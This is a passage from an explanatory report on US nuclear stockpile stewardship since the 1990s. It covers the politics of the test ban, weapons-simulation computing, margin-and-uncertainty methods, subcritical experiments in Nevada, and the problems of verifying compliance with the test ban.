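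With Safeguard F, the administration addressed the Pentagon's worry about a serious defect in a weapon. The secretaries of defense and energy first receive advice from the three laboratory directors, the commander of Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their departments. If the secretaries can no longer certify high confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon they both consider critical to deterrence, they inform the president, who consults Congress. The president can then withdraw from the treaty under its "supreme national interests" clause and order whatever tests the problem requires.

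Relying on withdrawal had two advantages over a 500-ton clause. Other countries did not have to agree to anything new, because treaties of this kind normally contain a withdrawal clause. And a country that has left the treaty can test at full yield, which JASON thought might be necessary if a weapon had a grave defect. The political disadvantage was that a president who wanted one test would have to abandon the whole treaty, and other countries would probably test too.

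In safeguard F, Clinton promised only that he "would be prepared" to withdraw, so withdrawal would not be automatic. Hecker expected the clause to be extremely hard to use and took the announcement to mean the end of testing. Senator Joseph Biden pointed out in 1999 that Clinton's statement could not bind later presidents either. The more valuable part for the directors was probably the procedure, which required them to say formally each year whether they still trusted the weapons. Any government that had neglected their laboratories would have to worry about their answer.

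### What Clinton promised to pay

Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida, three critics of the programme, say that the government bought the laboratories' acquiescence "behind closed doors". "The Stockpile Stewardship Charade", their article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says the government promised the laboratories and production plants $4.5 billion a year for ten years in return.

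The official documents of 1993 to 1995 confirm a promise of money but not that figure. In his directive of November 1993, Clinton wrote that the plan would require "increased funding". He told officials to use the planners' cost estimates as a long-term guide and to work out exact sums in each year's budget. Von Hippel, who joined the White House science office that September, found Bell forcing the budget office to accept a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme and to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (Clinton, 1995) commits the president to working with Congress to support the programme "over the next decade and beyond", but does not give a sum.

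The critics' figure most closely matches the estimate by Reis's team of $4 billion to $5 billion a year, which has a midpoint of $4.5 billion and covers the same ten years. But most of the team came from the laboratories that would receive the money, and the official budget was lower for some time afterwards. The Department of Energy's *The Stockpile Stewardship and Management Program* (May 1995) projected $3.6 billion for fiscal 1996, rising to about $4 billion by fiscal 1998, and the department hoped to reduce even that through better management. Officials may have agreed on $4.5 billion privately or later, but no president can guarantee ten years of funding, because Congress votes on it annually.

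Funding rose after the 1995 decision. Congress appropriated $3.2 billion for nuclear weapons activities in fiscal 1995, the lowest figure since the Cold War, and the Department of Energy requested $4.53 billion for fiscal 2000, about 42% more before allowing for inflation. Mello, Lichterman and Weida estimate that roughly comparable work averaged about $4 billion a year during the Cold War, in 1999 dollars.

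### Two design laboratories or one?

Livermore's role in designing nuclear weapons was at stake, as well as its budget. A task force under Robert Galvin had recommended that the Energy Department phase down the laboratory's design work, and in May 1995 the department was still considering the idea. The country had no new weapons to design, so it was hard to see why it needed two competing design laboratories.

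On 25 September, six weeks after the test ban announcement, Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories. He linked the two decisions in his *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* (Clinton, 1995). He said that assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had allowed him to choose zero yield, and that the stewardship programme now required stable funding and the "continued vitality" of all three laboratories.

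O'Leary gave a more specific reason. The Pentagon was "not comfortable" without an independent review of Los Alamos's work, and Livermore would provide it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995). A University of California panel had similarly advised keeping three laboratories for about ten years, until the science of judging weapons without tests was better developed. (The university ran both design laboratories, so its panel was not a disinterested party.)

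While testing continued, a test in Nevada could settle a dispute between designers and expose a mistaken judgement. Without tests, another team of experts with its own computer models is one of the few checks left, so the argument for a second opinion is a good one. But it only justifies keeping a competent group of reviewers, which could be much smaller than Livermore.

### Payoff or necessity?

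Mello, Lichterman and Weida call stewardship a "political payoff" to end the laboratories' resistance to a test ban. In their account, the end of testing left the laboratories short of work. Instead of finding civilian projects, the laboratories looked for a new justification for their old ones and invented technical challenges that had little to do with maintaining weapons. The production plants joined in because the laboratories needed votes from more states in Congress. The critics quote a Democratic Senate aide who thought that the laser and the Nevada site deserved no money, but whose senator would not "get in the way of the CTBT".

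They also argue on technical grounds that the laboratories would not have needed an expensive substitute for reliability tests of stockpiled weapons if they had thought those tests unnecessary.

*Without Testing* (Martz, 2014) probably gives the best account of what the laboratories lost when testing ended. Martz, a plutonium specialist at Los Alamos, calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut". Tests and a steady supply of new weapons had let designers leave gaps in their understanding of the physics, and after 1992 the laboratories had neither. Nobody knew whether decades of ageing changed the way plutonium compresses, or how much plutonium would break off into the boost gas and cool it.

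The Energy Department's figures of May 1995 support part of this. The average weapon was 12 or 13 years old, with a design life of 20 to 25 years. The department also expected to cut the number of weapon types from more than 25 to seven, so a fault in one type would disable a larger share of the arsenal. These are reasons to inspect weapons more closely and study their materials, but they don't establish that the country needed the largest laser in the world.

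JASON's endorsement has a similar limit. Its 1995 study supports a stewardship programme, but the published summary does not give a cost for one. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995), a review of an earlier JASON study of stewardship, Mello complained that the Energy Department had not asked the group which projects were essential or which gave the best value. He also thought that Drell and others were too close to the department to count as independent. The complaint about independence is weaker for the 1995 study, whose authors included career weapons designers and still found little use for small tests. The complaint about value is harder to dismiss, because a technical case for spending $4 billion a year should compare it with spending $2 billion.

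The participants' own words fit both readings. Reis has said that the laboratories were sceptical but "willing to give it their best shot if resources were available". Hecker said that Reis used the ban to argue for a bigger budget, and that he went with Reis to lobby Congress. But Hecker also said he would choose a vigorous research programme over an occasional test, because he feared that a laboratory that only tested a weapon now and then would lose its best scientists and be unable to cope when something went seriously wrong. A director would say this whether he wanted money for his institution or sincerely believed that good judgement kept the weapons reliable.

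Knowing the order in which the planners worked would help to separate the two motives. The technical reading is stronger if they derived the facilities from a list of possible defects, while the critics are right if they began with the old budget and looked for ways to spend it. The known facts somewhat favour the critics. Narath spoke of the old budget as the starting point, the team's estimate came out at about the same level, and each laboratory got one major project. A purely technical plan could have divided the projects so evenly, since the facilities study different parts of a weapon, but that would be a convenient coincidence. The task force's August 1993 report and the records of the team's meetings could show which came first.

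Another way to check whether certification depended on a facility is to look at what the directors did when it arrived late or failed to perform. If they kept certifying the weapons without it, it was not a condition of certification, even if it was useful. This check works poorly for the early years, because Hecker's plan relied on experienced designers to vouch for the weapons until the new tools were ready. It becomes more informative as those designers retire.

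The evidence from 1993 to 1995 suggests that a programme was needed for technical reasons, but that much of its size and shape was due to politics. Somebody had to inspect ageing weapons and train successors to the people who had tested them, and only the laboratories could do it. That also allowed them to set conditions for their support, which Clinton needed before he could go to the Senate.

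## Computer simulation in place of test explosions

The part of Reis's plan that called for fast computers became the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Department of Energy began in 1995. Its goal was "virtual testing", using a three-dimensional computer model of an exploding weapon accurate enough to show whether an old or altered weapon would still work. The programme continues as Advanced Simulation and Computing. It is the part of stewardship that comes closest to directly replacing the tests, but critics thought the existing weapons hardly needed it.

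### Why simple codes used to be enough

A weapons code is a program that divides a model of the weapon into small cells and calculates, in very short time steps, how material, heat and radiation move between them. While testing lasted, designers could manage with one- or two-dimensional codes. The weapons' symmetry helped because such a simplified view of a main part represented the whole part fairly well, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), a review by Congress's audit office.

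Designers made up for physics missing from their codes by tuning adjustable numbers, known as knobs, that stand in for processes nobody has modelled properly. They set the knobs so that the code reproduced past tests, then used the same settings to predict the next one. If the prediction was wrong, they adjusted the knobs again to fit the new measurement. This works well when the next device resembles the last, but it is much less reliable for a device unlike any already tested, because a setting that makes up for missing physics in one weapon may be wrong for another.

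Ageing can also make a weapon less symmetrical. Suppose an inspector finds a crack in one side of the high explosive. A two-dimensional code treats the weapon as the same all the way round its axis, so it can only represent the crack as a circular groove, which would disturb the implosion quite differently. A three-dimensional code can model the crack where the inspector found it.

### From an archived test to a judgement

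According to the Department of Energy, the laboratories first split the operation of a weapon into a sequence of steps. They studied each step with its own models and experiments, then recombined the steps in large codes that simulate the whole weapon. Los Alamos and Livermore wrote competing codes for the nuclear parts, while Sandia modelled components such as the arming and firing systems.

Scientists then had to check whether the codes were right. To validate a code, they use it to simulate a device that exploded in Nevada decades ago and compare the result with the recorded measurements. They also use it to predict the results of new laboratory experiments, such as shocks in plutonium or the burning of fusion fuel under a laser. A separate check, verification, shows whether the program solves its equations correctly. If the code does well, analysts can apply it to a weapon in the stockpile.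 They enter the measurements of a crack, or the properties of a replacement part, and calculate how much the yield would differ from that of the tested version.

Validation started slowly. The department set up a formal programme for it only in fiscal 1999, and requested $13 million for it out of a total of $516 million for computing. An expert panel complained that year that the laboratories' presentations did not show a close link between experiments and software. An earlier review of the code for primaries was more positive, finding that its writers were using data from both experiments and past tests.

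More than 60% of the weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, according to GAO. The department wanted its codes and a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second ready by 2004, so that people who remembered real tests could judge whether the simulated ones looked right. Hecker had described much the same plan to Shalikashvili in 1995.

### Margins and uncertainties

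A simulation might predict a primary's yield, but someone still has to decide whether that yield is enough. According to the National Academies, in 2001 the laboratories began using a common method for this, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. It feeds into the directors' annual assessment of the stockpile. A JASON study (Eardley et al., 2005) examined the method and its performance "gates", the conditions a weapon must meet at each critical stage.

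The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* illustrates a gate with the yield of the primary, which must exceed some minimum to ignite the secondary. Let V be the best estimate of the yield at the low end of its normal range, and T the best estimate of the minimum. The margin is the distance between them:

M = V − T

Both estimates could be wrong. The true yield might be lower than V by as much as U1, and the true minimum might be higher than T by as much as U2. The total uncertainty is

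U = U1 + U2

If the ratio M/U is greater than 1, the lowest credible yield is above the highest credible minimum.

In an invented example, a new primary is expected to yield 8 kilotons and needs to yield at least 5. Twenty years later, ageing has reduced the expected yield to 7.4 kilotons.

| Situation | V | T | M | U1 + U2 = U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weapon | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 2.0 |
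| Aged, no new data | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Aged, better data and codes | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Aged, fresh boost gas, no new data | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 2.0 |

In the third row the weapon is worse than when it was new, but the laboratory has more confidence in it because research has reduced the uncertainty. In the last row a maintenance crew has restored the original ratio by changing the gas (assuming that stale gas caused the whole loss), without any new research. JASON had recommended this kind of cheap improvement in 1995. A government can pay for research or maintenance to raise confidence, and the ratio alone doesn't show which is the better value.

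New data can also reduce the margin. If experiments showed that the primary in the third row really needed 5.8 kilotons, the margin would fall to 1.6 kilotons and the ratio to 1.6, even with the smaller uncertainty.

A ratio just above 1 is not enough, because U is an estimate rather than a hard limit on the possible error. If the error in T follows a bell curve and U2 is one standard deviation, there is about a 16% chance that the true minimum is higher than T + U2. The National Academies found that the laboratories had not agreed whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two. A ratio of 2 under the first convention is a ratio of 1 under the second. The laboratories therefore wanted ratios well above 1.

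The ratio can also hide what kind of uncertainty is involved. In one weapon type, loose manufacturing might make 10% of the warheads duds. In another, the warheads might all be alike, but scientists think there is a 10% chance that they have misjudged a property of the material and every warhead will fail. Either way, a given warhead has a 90% chance of working. Using two warheads raises the chance of at least one success to 99% with the first type, but doesn't help with the second. Ageing and design errors can easily produce the second problem, which would be much more serious for a country with only a few weapon types.

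The academies' committee considered the method sound and valuable, partly because it had made the laboratories give as much attention to uncertainties as to margins. For instance, they could calculate M/U for gas of different ages and decide when to replace the bottle. But much of the work was unfinished. The National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* reports that, about seven years after the laboratories adopted the method, a senior manager at Sandia described uncertainty quantification as a goal "at this point, not a reality".

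### The machines and their cost

The programme's computers have become about a million times faster since 1997. The figures below mix design speeds with benchmark results, so the comparison is rough.

| Date | Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Cray YMP, used for some existing weapons | About 1 billion |
| 1997 | ASCI Red, Sandia | 1.8 trillion |
| 1999 | One machine each at Los Alamos and Livermore | 3 trillion |
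| 2004 | The programme's target | 100 trillion |
| 2026 | El Capitan, Livermore | 1.8 quintillion |

El Capitan was the fastest computer in the world until June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine more than 20% faster, overtook it (TOP500, 2026). It was still second in November (Xinhua, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the weapons programme within the Department of Energy, expects to fully deploy two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). They will run AI agents as well as conventional simulations.

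The early budgets rose quickly. In 1995 the department expected to spend $1.7 billion on the initiative from fiscal 1996 to 2001. By 1999 it expected to spend $2.9 billion over the same years, and $5.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2004. The request for fiscal 2000 was $692 million, more than twice the original estimate for that year.

Software and supporting equipment, such as storage and displays, accounted for $3.9 billion of the $5.2 billion. Computers accounted for $776 million, or about 15%. The rest paid for buildings, university research and coordination.

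GAO blamed part of the increase on poor estimates and weak control. The department had planned for the three laboratories to share one computer, capable of 3 trillion operations per second, over a network. The network technology wasn't ready, so the department bought a second machine, and the pair cost almost $220 million. The department did not track the cost of individual projects. Half of Sandia's software projects were late or delayed by changes in funding and plans. The department also announced a world speed record for the Los Alamos machine without mentioning that it had used an easier test than the one in the contract. The machine's speed on the contract's test would have been half as high.

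Livermore's part of the computing budget has recently shrunk. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) puts it at $297 million for fiscal 2025 and requests $233 million for fiscal 2027. Over the same period the laboratory's wider budget for stockpile research and engineering grows from $1.17 billion to $1.36 billion. (Los Alamos and Sandia have computing budgets of their own, so the national figure is higher.)

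### How much computing did the weapons need?

Officials told GAO that the zero-yield decision had driven up the cost. Their original 1995 budget was meant to make the computers 1,000 times more powerful. After Clinton announced the decision that August, they aimed for 100,000 times, because the weapons would have to last far beyond their design lives and simulation would have to replace tests.

A permanent ban does require the stockpile to last longer. But the United States had already gone three years without a test, and JASON saw little use in the small tests that Clinton gave up in August 1995 unless they continued indefinitely. It is hard to see why losing them would multiply the need for computing by a hundred. The timing fits the political explanation at least as well, because by then the directors' support for the treaty depended on the programme.

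The department's technical argument for the 2004 target started from a two-dimensional calculation that took up to 500 hours on a Cray YMP. In three dimensions it would be 1,000 times larger, and better physics could make it another 100,000 times larger. Planners wanted even the largest calculations to finish within several days, and concluded that they needed 100 trillion operations a second.

These figures don't lead to the target of 100 trillion operations a second. A computer that fast, about 100,000 times faster than a Cray, could finish the three-dimensional calculation in around five hours. If the two increases multiply, it would need 57 years for the version with better physics, which El Capitan could in principle finish in a little over a day. The planners may have intended to use simpler physics, or the two increases may overlap. The target was a reasonable goal for 2004, but the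 arithmetic doesn't show that vouching for the weapons required at least that speed.

### Why not just replace the part?

Mello, Lichterman and Weida objected to the whole idea, arguing in Issues in Science and Technology that no amount of computing about a cracked or ageing component could give more confidence than "simply replacing that component". Designers had created every weapon in the stockpile on computers that by 1999 would have cost perhaps $10,000. The department already had the data to certify those designs, and would need more testing, "real or virtual", only if it changed them. The critics suspected that changing the designs was the programme's real purpose.

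According to GAO's summary, the department replied that exact replacement is often impossible because many of the processes and technologies used to make the weapons no longer exist. A factory has to use new materials or methods, and somebody then has to test the new part in some way and certify that it won't harm the weapon's performance. Defense Secretary Brown had raised the same problem in 1978, and the rebuilt W68, which lost yield for unexplained reasons, shows that it can be serious.

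This reply is valid, but it applies to only a small part of the weapon. Engineers can check a new radar or firing circuit directly, so only the nuclear parts are difficult. Even for those, a nearly identical replacement is the easiest case for a code, because the rebuilt weapon stays close to one that was exploded in Nevada. The department's argument shows that the laboratories need good codes and people who can use them, but it is much less help in deciding how fast the computers should be.

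Weapons are moving further from the designs that were tested, as critics predicted, and this strengthens the case for more computing. The Department of Energy is now working on seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, and GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) lists design and certification alongside maintenance among the uses of simulation. The need for large computers therefore depends partly on weapons policy. A government that only copied its old warheads could manage with less computing than one that wanted to alter them, provided its factories could copy the nuclear parts closely enough.

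### What a simulation cannot establish

The National Academies identified five limits on the accuracy of the codes. The codes left out some physical processes, perhaps including ones nobody had recognised, and modelled others only crudely. The input data were imprecise, and there were few experiments to check the results against. The computers of the time were also too small and slow to run the best physics models in enough detail. Faster computers deal with this last problem and may allow better models of processes that scientists already understand, but they can't supply missing measurements or add effects that nobody knows about.

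Scientists can measure the error in a model only by comparing it with an experiment, which the committee called "the only connection between a simulation and reality". Even if a code matches a hundred old tests, there is no formula for how accurate it will be for a weapon that differs from all of them, so an expert has to judge whether the new case is similar enough. The reasoning can also become circular, because scientists use the codes to decide which uncertainties matter most, and running a code cannot show the importance of a process missing from it.

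The stockpile is ageing, but the archive contains little direct evidence about warheads that have been in storage for decades, because the laboratories rarely tested old ones. If scientists have measured how an old material has changed, a good code can estimate the effect on yield. If ageing causes a change that nobody has thought to measure, the simulation will leave it out and may wrongly show that the weapon works. A nuclear test would reveal such a fault even if nobody could explain it.

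The same problem is worse for a wholly new design or a major repair of a primary. Simulation can narrow the range of likely results, but the remaining error is largest where the weapon differs most from anything in the archive.

Laboratory experiments can replace some of the missing data, particularly on how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. But each experiment reproduces only part of the explosion. To predict what a complete weapon will do, scientists must combine the results in a computer code, and without a nuclear test they cannot check its prediction directly.

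## Subcritical experiments in Nevada

Scientists can still compress plutonium with high explosives, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows. The United States has done this in tunnels under the Nevada desert since July 1997. These subcritical experiments come closer to what the treaty forbids than any of the other research that replaced nuclear tests. Because they use bomb materials at the country's former nuclear test site, they are valuable to weapons designers but difficult for other governments to trust.

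### What "subcritical" means

A plutonium nucleus releases about three neutrons when it splits. Some escape from the metal, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause new fissions. Physicists use the letter k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, so the plutonium is subcritical. If k is exactly 1, the plutonium is critical and the reaction sustains itself, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows. Compressing plutonium raises k, because a neutron is then more likely to hit a nucleus before it escapes.

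In compressed metal a generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so 100 generations take about a millionth of a second. If an experiment holds k at 0.99 for that long, one initial fission leads to about 63 fissions in all. If k is 1.001, it leads to about 105, and if k is 1.2, to about 400 million.

Under the US reading of the treaty, an experiment with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.99 is legal and one at 1.001 is not, although either would release far too little nuclear energy to notice. Telling them apart requires instruments next to the plutonium, so other countries can't check compliance from a distance.

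Weapons scientists distinguish three experiments in which high explosives compress metal:

| Experiment | What the explosive compresses | What it releases | US reading of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamic | A substitute for plutonium that cannot sustain a chain reaction | Chemical energy | Allowed |
| Subcritical | Usually plutonium, kept below the critical point | Chemical energy and a trace from fissions that die out | Allowed |
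| Hydronuclear | Plutonium or uranium that briefly passes the critical point | Chemical energy and a nuclear yield under four pounds of TNT | Forbidden |

GAO explains that hydrodynamic experiments are named for the way metal starts to behave like a liquid under enough pressure and shock. They are useful for studying the shape and timing of an implosion. But they use a substitute metal in place of plutonium, and Chris Frankle, a Los Alamos physicist, calls subcritical experiments "our only source of ground truth" on plutonium driven by explosives.

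The Americans check in advance that each experiment will stay subcritical. DNFSB's *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026), from the independent federal board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, describes a "dynamic criticality safety evaluation" that staff must complete for every experiment. The board is concerned with the facility's safety, but the evaluation also bears on whether the experiment complies with the treaty.

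### From sealed alcoves to an underground laboratory

The tunnels were originally dug for ordinary nuclear tests. In 1968 workers drilled two shafts for a test that never happened, and one of them, U1a, later gave the complex its name. A horizontal tunnel added 20 years later was used for a full-scale test, Ledoux, in 1990. After testing stopped, the engineer Ron Cosimi suggested using the complex for a new kind of experiment. In *Answers from underground*, a history in Los Alamos's own magazine, Gibson (2025) quotes his reason: "We had to prove we could do something, and we could learn something."

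At first each experiment used up an alcove in the tunnel wall, which crews then sealed and filled with grout. Crews later tried small vertical holes in the tunnel floor, moving 20 feet each time. In 2003 the laboratories installed Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines meant for a single experiment, and they still use it. The plutonium and explosive now go inside a steel vessel that contains the debris. Crews later seal the used vessel at the end of a tunnel and can use the experiment room again. The complex, officially named PULSE since 2024, has almost two miles of tunnels about 1,000 feet underground.

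The 34th experiment took place on 14 May 2024, according to *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024). There has been an average of just over one a year since 1997, a far slower pace than in the testing era. The 34th experiment was the first since September 2021. Livermore had planned it for August 2023 as the first of three in a series called Nimble, as Defense Daily's *Livermore’s Next Subcritical Test Coming This Year* reported. NNSS, which runs the Nevada site, said the experiment performed as predicted and produced no self-sustaining reaction.

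Los Alamos planned to start a series of five subcritical experiments in early 2026. In February it approved a six-foot vessel for an upcoming experiment, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026). The laboratory has experiments scheduled into 2032, and NNSA wants to carry them out more often. It is planning another hoist, partly so that a single breakdown doesn't delay the work.

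### What the experiments measure

Cygnus takes X-ray pictures of the metal as it implodes. They show how fast it moves, how its density changes and whether the implosion is symmetrical. Other instruments record several hundred channels of data in a few millionths of a second. Scientists use the results to check their computer codes.

The experiments provide some of the information that the codes lack. If old plutonium compresses differently from new plutonium, an experiment can show the difference even when nobody knows the cause. But the experiments stop well short of boosting, so scientists still have to calculate the final yield.

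Ageing is one of the main official reasons for the programme. Plutonium is radioactive, and each decay knocks atoms out of place and leaves a little helium in the metal. Researchers can test the effects by compressing old and new samples in the same way and comparing them. Gibson's article lists ageing among the subjects that the experiments help to model, but doesn't report what they have found. John Lestone, another Los Alamos physicist, expects a machine still under construction to provide "much-needed data" on ageing.

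The public evidence on plutonium ageing is rather thin for a programme of this length. The government still judges that it does not need nuclear tests, which is some reassurance, since officials who had seen old plutonium fail would presumably say otherwise. But much of the data is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the government's confidence comes from the experiments and how much from inspecting the weapons.

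Cosimi concedes that the early experiments produced less sophisticated data than today's, but says they also helped to "keep the testing capability alive". Clinton had promised in 1995 to maintain the basic ability to resume testing, and the experiments gave staff useful practice in lowering plutonium down a shaft and recording what happened in the next few microseconds. This fits both readings of stewardship, because the experiments supplied real measurements that no other kind of experiment could, and also gave the Nevada site a reason to keep its staff.

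### Zeus and Scorpius

The laboratories are building two more machines underground. Zeus will send a burst of neutrons through plutonium as it implodes. The neutrons will cause fissions that give off gamma rays, and a detector will measure the gamma rays to determine how close k comes to 1, the value at which the reaction would sustain itself.

Scorpius, an X-ray machine about 400 feet long, will take a series of four pictures near the end of an implosion, a stage the laboratories decided in 2014 that they needed to understand better. It will also be able to examine a complete assembly, whereas scientists have mostly used Cygnus to view smaller experiments. Workers have to bring the accelerator down by lift in pieces, some of which fit with less than an inch to spare.

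GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) compares the original plans for Scorpius with estimates from 2025:

| Part of the project | Original cost and completion | Revised cost and completion |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpius itself | $1.8 billion, May 2030 | About $2.2 billion, January 2033 |
| Its tunnels, power, cooling and control rooms | $560 million, December 2026 | $830 million, November 2029 |

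GAO's July 2026 report puts the total cost of Scorpius, Zeus and the underground works at about $3.3 billion. In March 2023 the estimate was $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion, according to GAO, and NNSA said it needed both machines by 2030. The new total is roughly what Congress gave the entire weapons programme in fiscal 1995, without adjusting for inflation.

Some of the causes are ordinary bad planning. The original budget for Scorpius left out work such as storing, integrating and testing the equipment. The tunnel contractor had little experience with large construction projects and overestimated how fast its crews would work. Officials also argued for two years over the fire extinguishing system. They stopped design work for four months in 2023 to review the system, decided it was suitable, and then dropped it in April 2025.

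NNSA caused part of the delay. It asked for $125 million less for Scorpius in fiscal 2025 because it had more urgent uses for the money. Yet in its internal 2024 plan, it gave the project the top rating for importance and listed it as needed within five years. NNSA may have meant both judgements, since an agency with several critical projects still has to choose among them. But the lower request suggests that the government could continue to vouch for its weapons for a few more years without Scorpius. The machine therefore looks much more like a way to improve confidence in the weapons than a requirement for having any.

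### New designs in a permitted channel

The people who use the experiments have also changed their aims. In the 1990s the case for stewardship was mainly about maintaining existing weapons. *A critical crew* (Gibson, 2025) profiles Candace Joggerst, a Los Alamos physicist who designs primaries and was preparing to try out one of her own for the first time, in a subcritical experiment planned for early 2026. The test director said the series would help to show "how weapons design changes nuclear behavior".

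This is legal under the US reading, which restricts explosions but not design work. Unlike a nuclear test, a subcritical experiment also can't prove that a new weapon will reach its full yield. But many supporters of the treaty wanted it to slow the development of new weapons as well as stop the explosions. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, counts slowing weapons development among the treaty's main benefits. Each improvement in the permitted experiments makes the ban slightly less effective at limiting design.

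It is hard to see how the rules could prevent this. The same X-ray picture can help a scientist judge an ageing weapon or improve a new one, and the same people do both jobs. A president can tell the laboratories not to develop new designs, as Clinton did, but a later president can reverse that instruction without breaking the treaty.

### A line that the treaty does not draw

The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define the term. The zero-yield standard is a shared understanding that the United States and others have stated outside the text. In 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council said that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Their statement helps establish that they shouldn't test, but it doesn't settle whether an experiment at a k of 1.001, just above critical, counts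 as a test.

Leaving the term undefined had some advantages. With a precise limit in grams or pounds, governments would have known how much they could get away with, and an exact technical definition might have revealed something about weapons. The disadvantage is that when two governments disagree about an experiment, neither can cite a text to support its position.

Even with an agreed definition, someone would have to detect a violation. Seismometers can pick up small underground explosions, but in a hydronuclear experiment the chemical explosive may release more energy than the nuclear reaction. From a distance, it could look exactly like a permitted experiment. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious events, but other countries can't demand one until the treaty enters into force.

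A government can also hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits close to the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. In a chamber, the space between the bomb and the rock weakens the signal, so the explosion looks smaller than it is.

Satellite pictures can show new tunnels, buildings and vehicles at a test site, but these don't prove that a country is breaking the test ban. The United States is digging tunnels in Nevada for Scorpius, which it regards as fully compliant. In a September 2023 post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear programmes from public evidence, described worrying levels of activity at the Russian, Chinese and American sites. A Chinese analyst looking at pictures of Nevada would have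 much the same difficulty judging compliance as an American one looking at pictures of Lop Nur, the Chinese test site.

### Accusations against Russia and China

In 2019 at least some American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was conducting very low-yield nuclear tests. Russia denied it. A year later the Wall Street Journal, citing a State Department report on compliance with arms agreements, reported that China might be doing the same. Lewis and his colleague Anne Pellegrino thought the newspaper had gone further than the report.

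A much more specific accusation followed in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had conducted decoupled nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. China called this "entirely unfounded" and said Washington was trying to "fabricate excuses for resuming" its own tests, according to Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. China had some reason to suspect American motives, since President Trump had called for new tests a few months earlier, but that doesn't settle what happened at Lop Nur.

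The accusation is hard to check from seismic evidence, which would be weak if China had decoupled the explosion successfully and also if there had been no nuclear explosion. American officials may have other intelligence, but other governments then have to take their word for it.

In 1995 JASON saw little value in very small tests, but it was advising a country with more than a thousand tests on record. If its judgment holds for other countries, a cheat would learn little from the explosions that are hardest to detect. China has conducted only about 45 tests, so its designers might learn more from a small one. Decoupling adds to the danger because it can make a test that is large enough to be useful look small.

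On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion in P Tunnel at the Nevada site to get better at detecting decoupled tests. NNSA (2026) said the researchers used high explosives and radioactive tracers, and took measurements with seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers. They will use the results to check the models that estimate what exploded from a faint signal.

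That should make it harder to hide a test of useful size. It can't do much about experiments very close to the critical point, which may produce no nuclear signal outside the tunnel. The experiment was itself an underground explosion at a nuclear test site. NNSA announced it the same day and explained its purpose, but a suspicious foreign government would again have had to rely on an official's word.

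### Visits and measurements

One remedy is to let the other side inspect the test site. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, during a dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. The scientists had an easier job than inspectors would have today, because they were measuring very large explosions that both governments admitted to.

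To check subcritical experiments, visitors would need to be present with radiation detectors. A growing chain reaction releases many more neutrons and gamma rays than one that dies out, so a detector close to the vessel could show that an experiment had gone well past the critical point. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the United States was open to working out a system for countries to observe one another's experiments in this way.

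Inviting observers raises two problems. The measurements might give away information about the weapon, so the host would want the instruments to reveal as little as possible. Observers can also confirm only the experiment they are invited to see, so a government could cheat in a different tunnel or after they had gone home. Regular visits would still make cheating harder, because inspectors would learn what normal work at the site looks like.

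NNSA has opened the Nevada site to some outsiders but has become less open with its safety overseers. In November 2023 it took a group of non-governmental experts into the room where Cygnus operates and answered their questions. In January 2026 it stopped giving the safety board regular reports from its Nevada office, without telling the board's staff, according to DNFSB (2026). The staff still observed work in the tunnels that spring.

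China and the United States have begun to discuss their own reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. China first raised the idea in meetings with American officials in 2026, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN. The two sides discussed visits to American national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities. The Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according to *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of the Western reports.

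In October 2026 these talks were still preliminary. Trump and Xi Jinping had met in September without discussing the visits, though American officials hoped to pursue the idea in person over the following months. China still refused any negotiations that might limit the growth of its arsenal. A laboratory tour would be a much smaller concession for China and might build some trust, but it wouldn't show what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020.

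## The National Ignition Facility

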